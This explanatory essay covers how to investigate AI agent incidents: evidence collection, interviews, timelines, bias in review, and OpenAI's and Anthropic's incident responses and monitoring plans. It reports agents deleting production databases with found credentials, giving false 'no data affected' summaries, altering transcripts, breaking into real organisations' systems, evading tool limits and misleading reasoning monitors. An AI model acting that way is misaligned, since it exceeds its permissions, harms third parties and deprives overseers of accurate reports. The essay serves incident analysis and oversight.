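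Forensic investigators follow an "order of volatility", which means they first copy whatever will vanish soonest. On an ordinary computer, they copy the working memory before the disk. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* mentions that an agent's own memory and the document stores it consults also change quickly. In the invented incident, the reviewer should keep the agent from starting new jobs and copy its session before questioning it.

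It helps to know in advance where an agent leaves traces. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, by reading its code and comparing the system's state before and after the assistant acted. A company could study its own agents this way before an incident, so that the staff on duty know which files to copy when one happens.

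Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for agent incidents that helps a reviewer decide what else to request. They sort causes into three kinds and match each kind to the records that could confirm it. The examples in the table apply this framework to the invented incident.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible example | Records to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | The standing instructions told the agent to finish clean-up jobs without asking | Standing instructions, exact model version, recent changes, logs from the connecting code |
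| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent met | The request was to "remove old tables" and didn't name them | The user's request, files the agent read, the permissions and state of each tool |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent took the customer table for a test copy | The agent's reasoning, answers and actions, with timestamps |

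Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for flaws that show in an agent's behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do. They accept that some causes fit more than one category, and would put each of these in the category most useful for choosing a remedy. They illustrate the framework with real cases but do not test whether two reviewers would classify the same incident the same way.

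They want the incident report to include the exact model version and redacted logs, and the developer to keep the complete logs for investigators. They also want the developer to record how the agent gained access to each tool, whether through a user's credential, the developer's, or an account it created itself. For the deleted table, this record could show who else was able to use the agent's credential.

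A reviewer can also rerun the job on a copy of the database, using the same model version and settings. If the agent deletes the customer table in several runs, it was capable of doing so that night. If it never deletes the table, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that does so in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without doing it. The test is weaker still if the company has since moved to a newer model, because the reviewer is no longer testing the model that was running that night.

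### Taking accounts separately

Colleagues who talk about an event can pick up details from each other, so the reviewer should interview the engineer and the shift lead separately, and before either has read the log. The wording of the questions also matters, because an engineer who is asked "Did you warn the shift lead before the deletion?" can tell which answer would help her.

The cognitive interview, which the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s, avoids such questions. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the place again, including what she could hear and how she felt, and then to report everything, however trivial. She may go through the events again in a different order, or describe them from someone else's position. The engineer might start with what was on her two screens at two o'clock and remember that a colleague had just come back with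 coffee, which gives the reviewer another person to ask. Describing someone else's view invites guesswork, so a reviewer of an AI incident could reasonably leave that part out.

*The cognitive interview*, a 1999 meta-analysis, combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. People who had a cognitive interview recalled many more correct details than people who had an ordinary one, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group recalled more correct details than about 81% of the second. The first group also gave more incorrect details, but that difference was only 0.28 standard deviations. The share of details that were correct was similar, at 85% for cognitive interviews and 82% for ordinary ones. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in a later review also called *The cognitive interview*, likewise found a large increase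 in correct details and a small increase in incorrect ones.

Suppose an ordinary interview produces 40 details and a cognitive interview 55 (both totals are invented). At those accuracy rates, the first contains about 33 correct details and 7 wrong ones, and the second about 47 and 8. The cognitive interview therefore gives the reviewer 14 more correct details and one more wrong one. This is worthwhile if somebody checks the details against records, but less so if they go straight into the final report, where a reader may take a longer statement to be more accurate.

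Few companies will have a trained interviewer available in the middle of the night. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, a 2025 study with about 90 participants, suggests a partial solution. Witnesses who had given an early account, to either a person or a chatbot, were more accurate and made up fewer details in a later interview than those who had given none. The study found no significant difference between the chatbot and the person. A company that uses a chatbot this way should check that it asks open questions and has not been given the incident ticket, since otherwise it could suggest answers to witnesses.

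### Building the timeline

The reviewer then puts every account into one timeline. A reader should be able to trace each entry to its source, as the Hugging Face investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote them. The timeline below assumes that the engineer made her first request aloud and typed the second in the chat channel.

| Time | Event | Source | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 02:05 | Engineer asks the shift lead to stop the agent | Engineer's statement | Shift lead remembers no request |
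| 02:08:00 | Agent's credential opens a session | Database log | None |
| 02:09:40 | Engineer repeats her request | Chat server, which stamped it 02:10:20 | Shift lead says this came after the deletion |
| 02:10:00 | Agent's credential deletes the customer table | Database log | Engineer blames the agent, manager blames an operator |
| 02:11:00 | Session closes | Database log | None |
| After 02:11 | "Cleanup complete, no data affected" | Agent's closing summary | The log shows a deletion |

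The third entry has a corrected timestamp because the chat server's clock ran forty seconds fast. The reviewer should leave the original timestamp visible so that anyone who doubts the correction can see what it changed. In this case, the correction changes whether the engineer's warning came in time.

The source column shows that the first entry comes from one person's memory and the second from a log. Without it, the two entries would look equally reliable. The conflict column shows that little is in dispute. Nobody denies that the table disappeared at 02:10, so the reviewer can concentrate on who deleted it and what the shift lead knew.

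### Questioning each source

The engineer says she saw the agent issue the command, but what she saw was a command appearing in the agent's window. An operator typing into the same session might have looked the same to her, so part of her statement is an inference. She is a much better source on the two requests she made herself. The manager was asleep at the time and knows only what others have passed on, so "operator error" is only as reliable as the evidence behind it.

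Next, the reviewer asks who could have changed each record. The database team may have permission to edit the log. Many chat programs let people edit their own messages, so the reviewer should get the server's edit history as well as the text on the screen.

Both the engineer and the shift lead would benefit from being believed, so their interests don't settle which of them is right. Having a reason to lie isn't evidence of lying, as the Horizon prosecutions showed. A statement that hurts its author deserves more weight. For example, if the shift lead says he heard something about stopping the agent but was busy with another alarm, he has little reason to make that up.

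When two accounts agree, the reviewer has to decide whether one corroborates the other. A simple test is to ask whether a mistake in one would also appear in the other. A summary written from the log would repeat any error in the log. A colleague who heard the engineer raise her voice at 02:05 would not repeat an error in the engineer's memory, unless the two had since talked about it.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

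Reviewers can calculate how much each piece of evidence should change their minds. The inputs below are illustrative, and the method matters more than the answers.

Let $A$ mean that the agent deleted the table unprompted, and $O$ that an operator deleted it by hand. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(O \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid O)}$$

The reviewer takes the odds that the agent did it, as estimated before seeing the evidence, and multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent did it than if it didn't.

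The reviewer starts at even odds between the agent and an operator having deleted the table. If the agent did it, the probability that the log would show the agent's credential is, say, 0.95. If an operator did it, that probability is only 0.10, because an operator would usually have used his own credential. The log entry is therefore 9.5 times more likely if the agent did it, which makes the odds 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

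The reviewer next considers the engineer's account. If the agent did it, the reviewer estimates a 0.8 chance that she would report seeing it. If an operator did it, she might still blame the agent, because she misread the window or wants to protect a colleague, and the reviewer estimates a 0.3 chance of that. Her account therefore multiplies the odds that the agent did it by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the probability to about 96%.

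The reviewer then receives a summary whose author has copied the log's statement that the agent's credential deleted the table. The summary would read the same whoever had deleted the table, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 96%. A reviewer who mistakes it for new evidence will multiply the odds by 9.5 again, get 99.6%, and think the chance of wrongly blaming the agent is about 1 in 240 when it is about 1 in 26.

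The log might also be false. Suppose there is a 7% chance that someone altered it, roughly the share of transcripts that agents had altered in the Hugging Face case. An altered entry is no help, so the reviewer gives it the same probability, 0.5, whoever deleted the table. The probability of seeing this entry is then

$$0.93 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.5 = 0.9185$$

if the agent did it, and

$$0.93 \times 0.10 + 0.07 \times 0.5 = 0.128$$

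if an operator did. The log now makes the agent only about 7.2 times likelier, and the probability from the log alone falls from 90% to 88%.

| Evidence | Probability that the agent did it |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Log | 90% |
| Log and engineer | 96% |
| Log, engineer and copied summary, wrongly counted as new | 99.6% |
| Log, with a 7% chance of alteration | 88% |
| The same log, and engineer | 95% |

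The chance that the log was altered matters little here because the log was already imperfect, but it matters much more to a reviewer who thinks the log is almost never wrong. With a 7% chance of alteration, even a log that otherwise never erred could raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to only about 96.5%.

Reviewers can also disagree about the starting probability. If operators had deleted tables by hand far more often than the agent had, a reviewer might start at 20% instead of 50%. The log and the engineer's account would then raise the probability to about 86%, ignoring the risk that the log was altered.

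The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, that an operator told the agent to delete the table. The log and the agent's window would look the same whether or not the operator had done so. If the reviewer starts by treating all three possibilities as equally likely, the probability that the agent acted unprompted is therefore only about 49%. More witnesses who saw the agent run the command would hardly help. The reviewer needs the agent's transcript, which should contain any instructions from the operator.

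The calculation is worth doing even with rough inputs, mainly because it makes the reviewer state the alternatives and which evidence could separate them. Some inputs can also come from records. If operators used the agent's credential for 20 of last year's 200 manual deletions, 0.10 is a reasonable figure. If they used it for 120, the log is much weaker evidence that the agent made the deletion. Two reviewers could write down their inputs separately and investigate the ones that differ most.

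A company needs more certainty for some decisions than for others. If it is 88% confident that the agent caused the incident, it should restrict the agent's access, because this does little harm if the agent wasn't responsible. The remaining 12% chance that an operator did it is far too low to justify disciplining one, but high enough that the company shouldn't announce publicly that no person was involved.

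### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Suppose the reviewer finds that the shift lead heard the second request and let the agent continue for another twenty seconds. Whether that was a bad decision depends on what he knew at the time, but the reviewer already knows that the table disappeared, which can distort the reviewer's judgement.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students a short description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result gave the British, on average, a 33.8% chance of winning. Those who had read that the British won thought the same description had justified a figure of 57.2%. Across 24 comparisons covering four events, telling people an outcome, sometimes a false one, raised its estimated probability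 by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts students considered important. Those who read that the British won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas won thought it much less relevant. Similarly, a reviewer who knows about the deletion may see the engineer's message as the obvious signal and overlook the thirty other messages the shift lead received in the same hour.

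FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a collection of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. A 2021 study with 890 participants found the effect, but two later ones did not, so the size of the bias in any particular review is uncertain.

Outcome bias is a separate problem, because it can affect people who know exactly what the risks were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision scored 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded.

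*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, which originally had only twenty students, with 692 people and found a larger effect. In the original, each student saw both versions of a case, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer, whereas in the replication different people judged the successes and the failures. The bias appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

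Professional reviewers also let the outcome affect how they judge the decisions that preceded it. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. The researchers had made a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or the reverse. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent than when it was temporary.

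Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than would be expected by chance on whether the care was appropriate and whether there had been human error. This suggests some consistency, but reviewers who all know how a case ended can share the same bias.

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is probably not enough either. Fischhoff tried this in a second experiment, and the students still overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome. A better method is to ask people who don't know the outcome. The reviewer could give a few shift leads from other teams a file that stops at 02:09:50, with everything their colleague could see by then, and ask whether they would stop the agent. The reviewer should also include files from nights when nothing went wrong,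 because anyone who receives a single file from an incident team will guess that something went wrong.

If eight out of ten shift leads would also have let the agent run, this one probably made an ordinary decision, and replacing him would prevent very little. The decision could still be a bad one that most shift leads make, in which case the company should change their training or give them a quicker way to pause an agent.

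### When the facts are settled but the cause is not

A reviewer can establish every event in the timeline and still face an argument about the cause. Nobody seriously disputes that a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in April 2026. According to The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, the agent ran into a mismatched credential, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the database. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* adds that the cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, but those made through the automated route the agent used took effect immediately.

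In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the token, the shared volume and the instant deletion were contextual factors. The agent also made a cognitive error if, as it later stated, it guessed that the command would affect only a test environment. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that others thought user error could not be ruled out. Live Science reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed an entire industry for connecting agents to live systems before making this safe.

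As in the dispute over Amazon's Kiro agent, these explanations are compatible. Without the token, the agent could not have deleted the volume, and with a 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have restored it immediately. The loss depended on all of these factors, so more evidence won't identify a single cause. A report is more useful if it lists each factor beside the person or company able to change it. Railway could add the delay for all its customers, which it has since done, and PocketOS could restrict its tokens whatever Railway did.

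Severity can remain in dispute for similar reasons. ITPro reported that Railway had recovered the data lost in the PocketOS incident. A reviewer who grades the incident by permanent loss would lower the grade on reading this, but one who grades it by disruption would not, because some of PocketOS's customers had already been unable to find bookings for people who had come to collect their cars.

Reviewers may also disagree about whether to count harm that nearly happened. If the company in the invented incident restored its table from a backup that had finished at 01:55, it lost almost nothing, but it was lucky if the next most recent backup was a week old. In that case, one reviewer could fairly call the incident minor and another could call it a serious near miss. Reviewers should give both grades and explain what each one measures, because an average would reflect neither the actual harm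 nor the danger.

### Recording dissent

International civil-aviation rules offer a model for handling disagreements that remain at the end of an accident investigation. When another country involved in the investigation objects to the draft report, the investigating country must either amend the draft or, if the objecting country wishes, attach that country's comments to the final version so that readers can judge the objection.

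A company's incident report can do this in a few lines. Each entry should state the disputed point, who disagrees, what evidence each side has and what would settle the matter. The person who disagrees should write or approve the wording, because a summary by the winning side may leave out the best argument. Two entries for the invented incident might read:

> The engineer says she first asked the shift lead to stop the agent at about 02:05. The shift lead does not remember this, and a colleague heard them talking but not what they said, so we make no finding and leave the matter unresolved. We find that the engineer sent a second request at 02:09:40, before the deletion. The shift lead disputes this because the chat server stamped the request 02:10:20 and we measured the clock's error only the next morning. The server's synchronisation history for that night would settle the dispute. We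 have asked for it and will update this entry by Friday.

These entries separate a question the reviewer could not answer from one the reviewer answered despite the shift lead's objection. That objection is specific enough to check, and writing only "accounts differ" for both questions would have left it out. If the synchronisation history shows that the clock was right at 02:10 and drifted later, the engineer's warning came twenty seconds after the deletion, and the reviewer will have to change the second finding.

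## What AI companies do to get accurate reports

A reviewer can record the engineer's objection only if the engineer is willing to raise it, which depends partly on how she expects her company to treat her afterwards. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about how they find and report incidents, including both current rules and plans. Their industry took many of its habits from Google.

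### Blameless post-mortems

Google's site reliability engineers keep its services running and handle outages. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of a 2016 Google handbook, tells teams to decide before anything goes wrong which events will require a post-mortem. Common triggers are any loss of data, a long or visible outage, and an on-call engineer having to step in, for example to reverse a software release. A monitoring failure is also a common trigger, because it usually means that a person found the problem before the software detected it. Anyone with a stake in an incident can also ask for a post-mortem. Senior engineers then check that the draft is complete, including whether the team saved the important data, and the team shares it as widely as is useful.

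A post-mortem is blameless if it identifies causes without accusing any person or team. Its writers assume that everyone meant well and "did the right thing with the information they had". Google reasons that people who expect punishment will hide problems. It also argues that a company can fix the systems people work with but not the people themselves, so writers should ask why somebody had incomplete or wrong information.

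In the invented incident, "operator error" would fail this test because it gives only a person's mistake as the cause. A blameless version might explain that operators and the agent could use the same credential and that the night shift had no quick way to pause the agent, both of which the company can change.

There is little evidence that this works. Google credits its post-mortems with fewer outages, and in a later handbook chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, it says that in its experience a blameless culture makes systems more reliable. It gives no figures for either claim, and it presumably made many other improvements over the same years. An increase in reports wouldn't settle the matter, since it could mean more candour or more failures. A better test would copy the hospital inspectors by searching the logs independently for incidents, then counting how many of them staff had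 reported before and after the company adopted the practice.

In an anecdote from Google, an engineer told a company-wide meeting in 2014 how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. The audience, which included Google's founders, applauded him, and he received two bonuses from colleagues. Such a response probably encourages people to admit mistakes that they corrected quickly. The anecdote doesn't show whether Google would treat an engineer equally well if he had waited an hour to tell anyone.

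The main objection to blameless reports is that they can hide responsibility. "No pause occurred" avoids blame, but it also omits who could have paused the agent and why that person didn't. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in has this weakness. It doesn't name the on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the test could continue, which is fair to them, but it also doesn't give their reason, which a blameless review is meant to find.

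A writer can be specific without accusing anyone by giving the role, the decision, the time and what the person knew, as in "At 02:05 the shift lead, who was dealing with another alarm, did not pause the agent." Everyone in the company will still know who the shift lead was, so blameless wording protects him only if his managers don't use the report to punish him. If there are signs that somebody lied or was reckless, the company needs a separate inquiry, because reviewers who assume that everyone had good intentions can't test whether they did.

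### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, ends with a plan to prevent a repeat. It introduces the security, monitoring and incident-response measures with the words "Changes made", although OpenAI was still developing several of them.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour | In use for some training, evaluations and internal coding, with more to come |
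| Notice to security and research staff when a monitor flags something | Connected, with notice within 30 minutes as a goal |
| A page to staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, with the option to end the experiment | In force |
| A pause if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is false | OpenAI "expects" it of the teams |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers the page | In development |
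| Severity levels that decide what staff must escalate | In development |
| Clear decision rights | Promised, with no holders named |

A severity-based trigger sets the response to a kind of behaviour in advance, so a tired engineer doesn't have to decide whether to wake her boss. OpenAI's examples of such behaviour include agents trying to get past a boundary, coordinating without permission, and getting round another company's security. Decision rights specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, tell the people affected or approve a restart.

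The pause rule could make the most difference, because it would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue a test and give them half an hour to make their case. On June 27, that burden fell on whoever wanted to stop the test.

#### Whom the plan would have helped

The responders on June 27 could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had already traced it to real activity by agents, so OpenAI would have expected them to pause the test. But they could still have argued that such activity was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "false positive" covers only flags for things that didn't happen, or also flags for things that happened but didn't matter. If it covers both, the staff could have given the same advice as before.

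The plan covers problems that employees notice as well as alerts from monitors. That could have helped the team that saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet around May 26, since OpenAI's proposed triggers cover both kinds of behaviour. But the 30-minute targets apply only to the monitors' alerts. OpenAI sets no deadline for acting on an employee's concern and doesn't say who has to receive it.

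The plan is strangely vague on this point. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Employees had noticed the agents' behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in. Better monitors would have helped, but OpenAI could have gained much more time by acting on what its staff had already seen.

Clear decision rights might also have changed the restart on July 7, two days after staff discovered that someone or something had taken over the package server. A named person who had to approve the restart would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the server. But that person would have needed the staff's observations from May and June as well as a list of repairs.

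Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an hour can pass between a monitor's flag and a pause. That is fast enough to interrupt a break-in that develops over several days, but too slow to stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database with a single call, or the one in the invented incident, which deleted the customer table two minutes after it opened its session. Only a check on each command before it ran could have prevented those deletions.

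### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

Anthropic has put much of its effort into finding unreported incidents. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It published the first results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

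The search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps to run such tests, had left the connection open. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident was in April. According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach hadn't detected the intrusions. Until July, the transcripts were apparently the only accounts of what had happened, and nobody had read them closely enough to notice the intrusions.

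Within four days of starting the search, Anthropic had notified the victims it could reach. This speed is commendable, but it meant Anthropic had to revise the July account twice.

#### The incident that the first search missed

The July search relied on AI agents, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts to give METR for an independent investigation. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January. As in the Hugging Face investigation, plans for outsiders to use the evidence led the company to discover how incomplete it was.

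Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is a fairly weak test of the method. A search with an independent 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time ($0.5^4 = 0.0625$). Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search. The result makes it unlikely that dozens of similar break-ins remain in those transcripts, but one or two might.

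#### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It said the models had attacked real companies because they believed everything they encountered was part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models often wrote this in their chains of thought.

To test this explanation, researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, clearer signs that it was real should have stopped it. These signs made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence became unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context,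 and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system.

In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". This admission is useful to anyone who has to interpret an agent's account of its own motives.

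The same method weakened one of the reassurances given in July. Anthropic had pointed out, with some caution, that its newest model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The model may have stopped by chance in the original run, and nobody could have known that from reading the original transcript alone.

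In its July post, Anthropic described its approach as "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" and promised to fix the problems as if they were entirely its own responsibility. This was generous to Irregular, but Anthropic attributed the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which left open who should have checked the internet connection. Anthropic was also charitable to the models, calling their belief in the simulation arguably reasonable, and this led it to the wrong explanation. Charity encourages people to speak up, but there is no good reason to think that it makes a model's reasoning more candid.

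#### Less serious cases

According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic first reviewed security tests that were meant to be offline, then expanded the review to tests that used real websites, its internal use of Claude, and training.

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders will find that claim hard to check because the company did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

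Some of the cases look like honest errors. ITmedia describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form but not to submit it. It pressed the button expecting another confirmation page, but this submitted the form. Other cases look more like persistence in trying to finish a task. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in one of the site's scripts and used it to do the calculation on the university's server.

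Anthropic's September statement that it had found nothing else as severe was consistent with all this, but a reader could easily have concluded there was nothing else to report. One of the October cases was a false tip that a model sent to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic found it on September 28, after the large search, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

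#### What the searches changed

On August 31, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before these incidents it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By that date it had introduced software that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a 30-minute notice, this could stop a deletion that takes a few seconds.

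The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October the company went further and cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable. Its blocking tools had stopped all of the reported cases when Anthropic tested them. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop kinds of misbehaviour the company hasn't yet found.

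Two of Anthropic's other findings should worry any company that relies on monitors, including OpenAI. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them too. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. OpenAI's pause rule depends on people making the same kind of judgement within half an hour. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning, and OpenAI would probably need to do the same.

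Regular publication is still mostly a promise. In September, Anthropic said it was establishing a process with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The October post suggests this has begun, but readers will need to see the criteria to know what the company leaves out.

Anthropic has also told the public much less about its staff than about its software. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company on September 2 that its answers to his earlier questions had not addressed whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw anything unusual before July 23, and had not fully explained its rules for escalating incidents to leaders. He also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. These questions matter because if an engineer had noticed strange traffic in May and been ignored, searching transcripts better would not fix that failure.

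METR's agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks, allows employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. The investigators may be able to find out how staff handled the early signs, a question that OpenAI's agreed list left out in August.

### The UK AI Security Institute's report

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own security testing. Anthropic, which summarises the case in its August post, says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Unlike in Anthropic's own cases, an accidental connection therefore can't be part of the explanation.

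Anthropic's summary mentions only its own model. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1633 and attributes the actions to agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Anthropic was writing about Claude, but someone who read only Anthropic's summary would think the problem involved just one developer.

The institute had different reasons to be careful about its account. It doesn't sell a model, so it had less to lose than the developers from an unflattering description of how the agents behaved. But it was running the test, so any weakness in its supervision would reflect badly on it. It could also observe two companies' agents, while each company can normally examine only its own.

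The institute's report has already helped Anthropic, which used parts of the incident in simulations to see whether other models would behave the same way. By September 9, Anthropic had not yet assessed the institute's transcripts as it had its own, but it planned to.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run continuously, and to alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. It also asked testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. Before a test begins, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This relies on the model's own report, but the supervisors can check it.

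### Five points of comparison

The table compares what the companies have published. "Not described" means the documents discussed here don't cover the point, though the company may well have an internal rule. Google's column describes its general practice for software failures, which may differ from how it now handles incidents involving AI.

| Question | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
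| Who may open a report? | Anyone with a stake can request a post-mortem | Monitors and employees can raise an alarm under the planned protocol, but who may open a formal report is not described | Not described |
| Can the person who reported it see and contest the final text? | Largely yes, since those involved can comment and should be satisfied before the team files it | Not described | Not described |
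| Does the company keep the raw records? | Reviewers check that the team saved the key data | It preserved the package server's storage in July, but a general rule is not described | It kept enough to search 481 million transcripts, but a general rule is not described |
| Does it date its corrections? | Not described | Yes, on its first public notice | Yes, but it made its largest correction in a separate post |
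| Do near misses count? | Some do, such as a release that an engineer reversed in time | Yes under the planned triggers, which include attempts | It has published some, but the criteria are not described |

Anthropic's July post has an update, dated August 3, that corrects the name of the test OpenAI was running. Anthropic made a far more important correction in its September post, where it withdrew the main explanation, so someone who finds only the July post may never learn of it. A dated note at the top of the July post, with a link to the September one, would solve this.

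Both AI companies go further on near misses than the laws that count only actual harm. OpenAI's proposed triggers would cover an agent that tries to get past a boundary and fails. Anthropic reported on August 31 that its models had exploited various faults in its test environments without compromising anything outside them. A company can publish such cases more easily when they make it look vigilant, so publishing a near miss that one of its own managers had caused would be a better sign of candour.

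The second row is the most important for frontline staff. Google's practice would have let the on-call engineer in the invented incident comment on "brief unavailability, operator error" before the company filed it. The AI companies could adopt the same rule with little effort by sending the draft to whoever raised the alarm and allowing a day for objections. OpenAI's plan does not include this step. One sentence from the team that noticed the message board in May, saying whom it told, would have filled the largest gap in OpenAI's August report.

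## Whether staff protections and legal duties make reports more accurate

An employee who expects her company to ignore her report or punish her for it may still be willing to report to someone outside the company. Airline crews in the United States have been able to do this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and licenses pilots.

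The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974 on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly once controllers had cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

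### How NASA handles a report

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 but soon decided that it would work better if NASA received the reports, since NASA can't take away anyone's licence. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. They put their name and phone number on a separate strip so that NASA's analysts can ring them about anything unclear. The analysts then date-stamp the strip and send it back, keeping no record of who wrote the report. They also remove names, airlines and exact dates from the text before it enters a public database.

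Federal rules forbid the FAA to use safety reports filed with NASA to punish anyone, except reports about accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the name attached. A pilot who files within 10 days also escapes a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence, and if the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

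The pilot claims the protection by showing the FAA the stamped strip. This gives the pilot a strong reason to file a report, but no reason to make it flattering, because the FAA doesn't need to see it. At most companies, the manager who reads an incident form may also decide what happens to the person who filled it in, so that person may benefit from making it flattering.

Nobody has shown how much NASA's reporting system improves safety, or whether its reports are more accurate than others. Flying has become much safer while the system has been running, but for many other reasons too, including better cockpit warning systems. People have filed more than two million reports, which suggests that they trust NASA to keep their names secret. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can tell from them how common a hazard is. Secrecy also limits accuracy, because once NASA has returned the strip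 that identifies the writer, nobody can ask the writer another question or compare the account with that flight's recorder.

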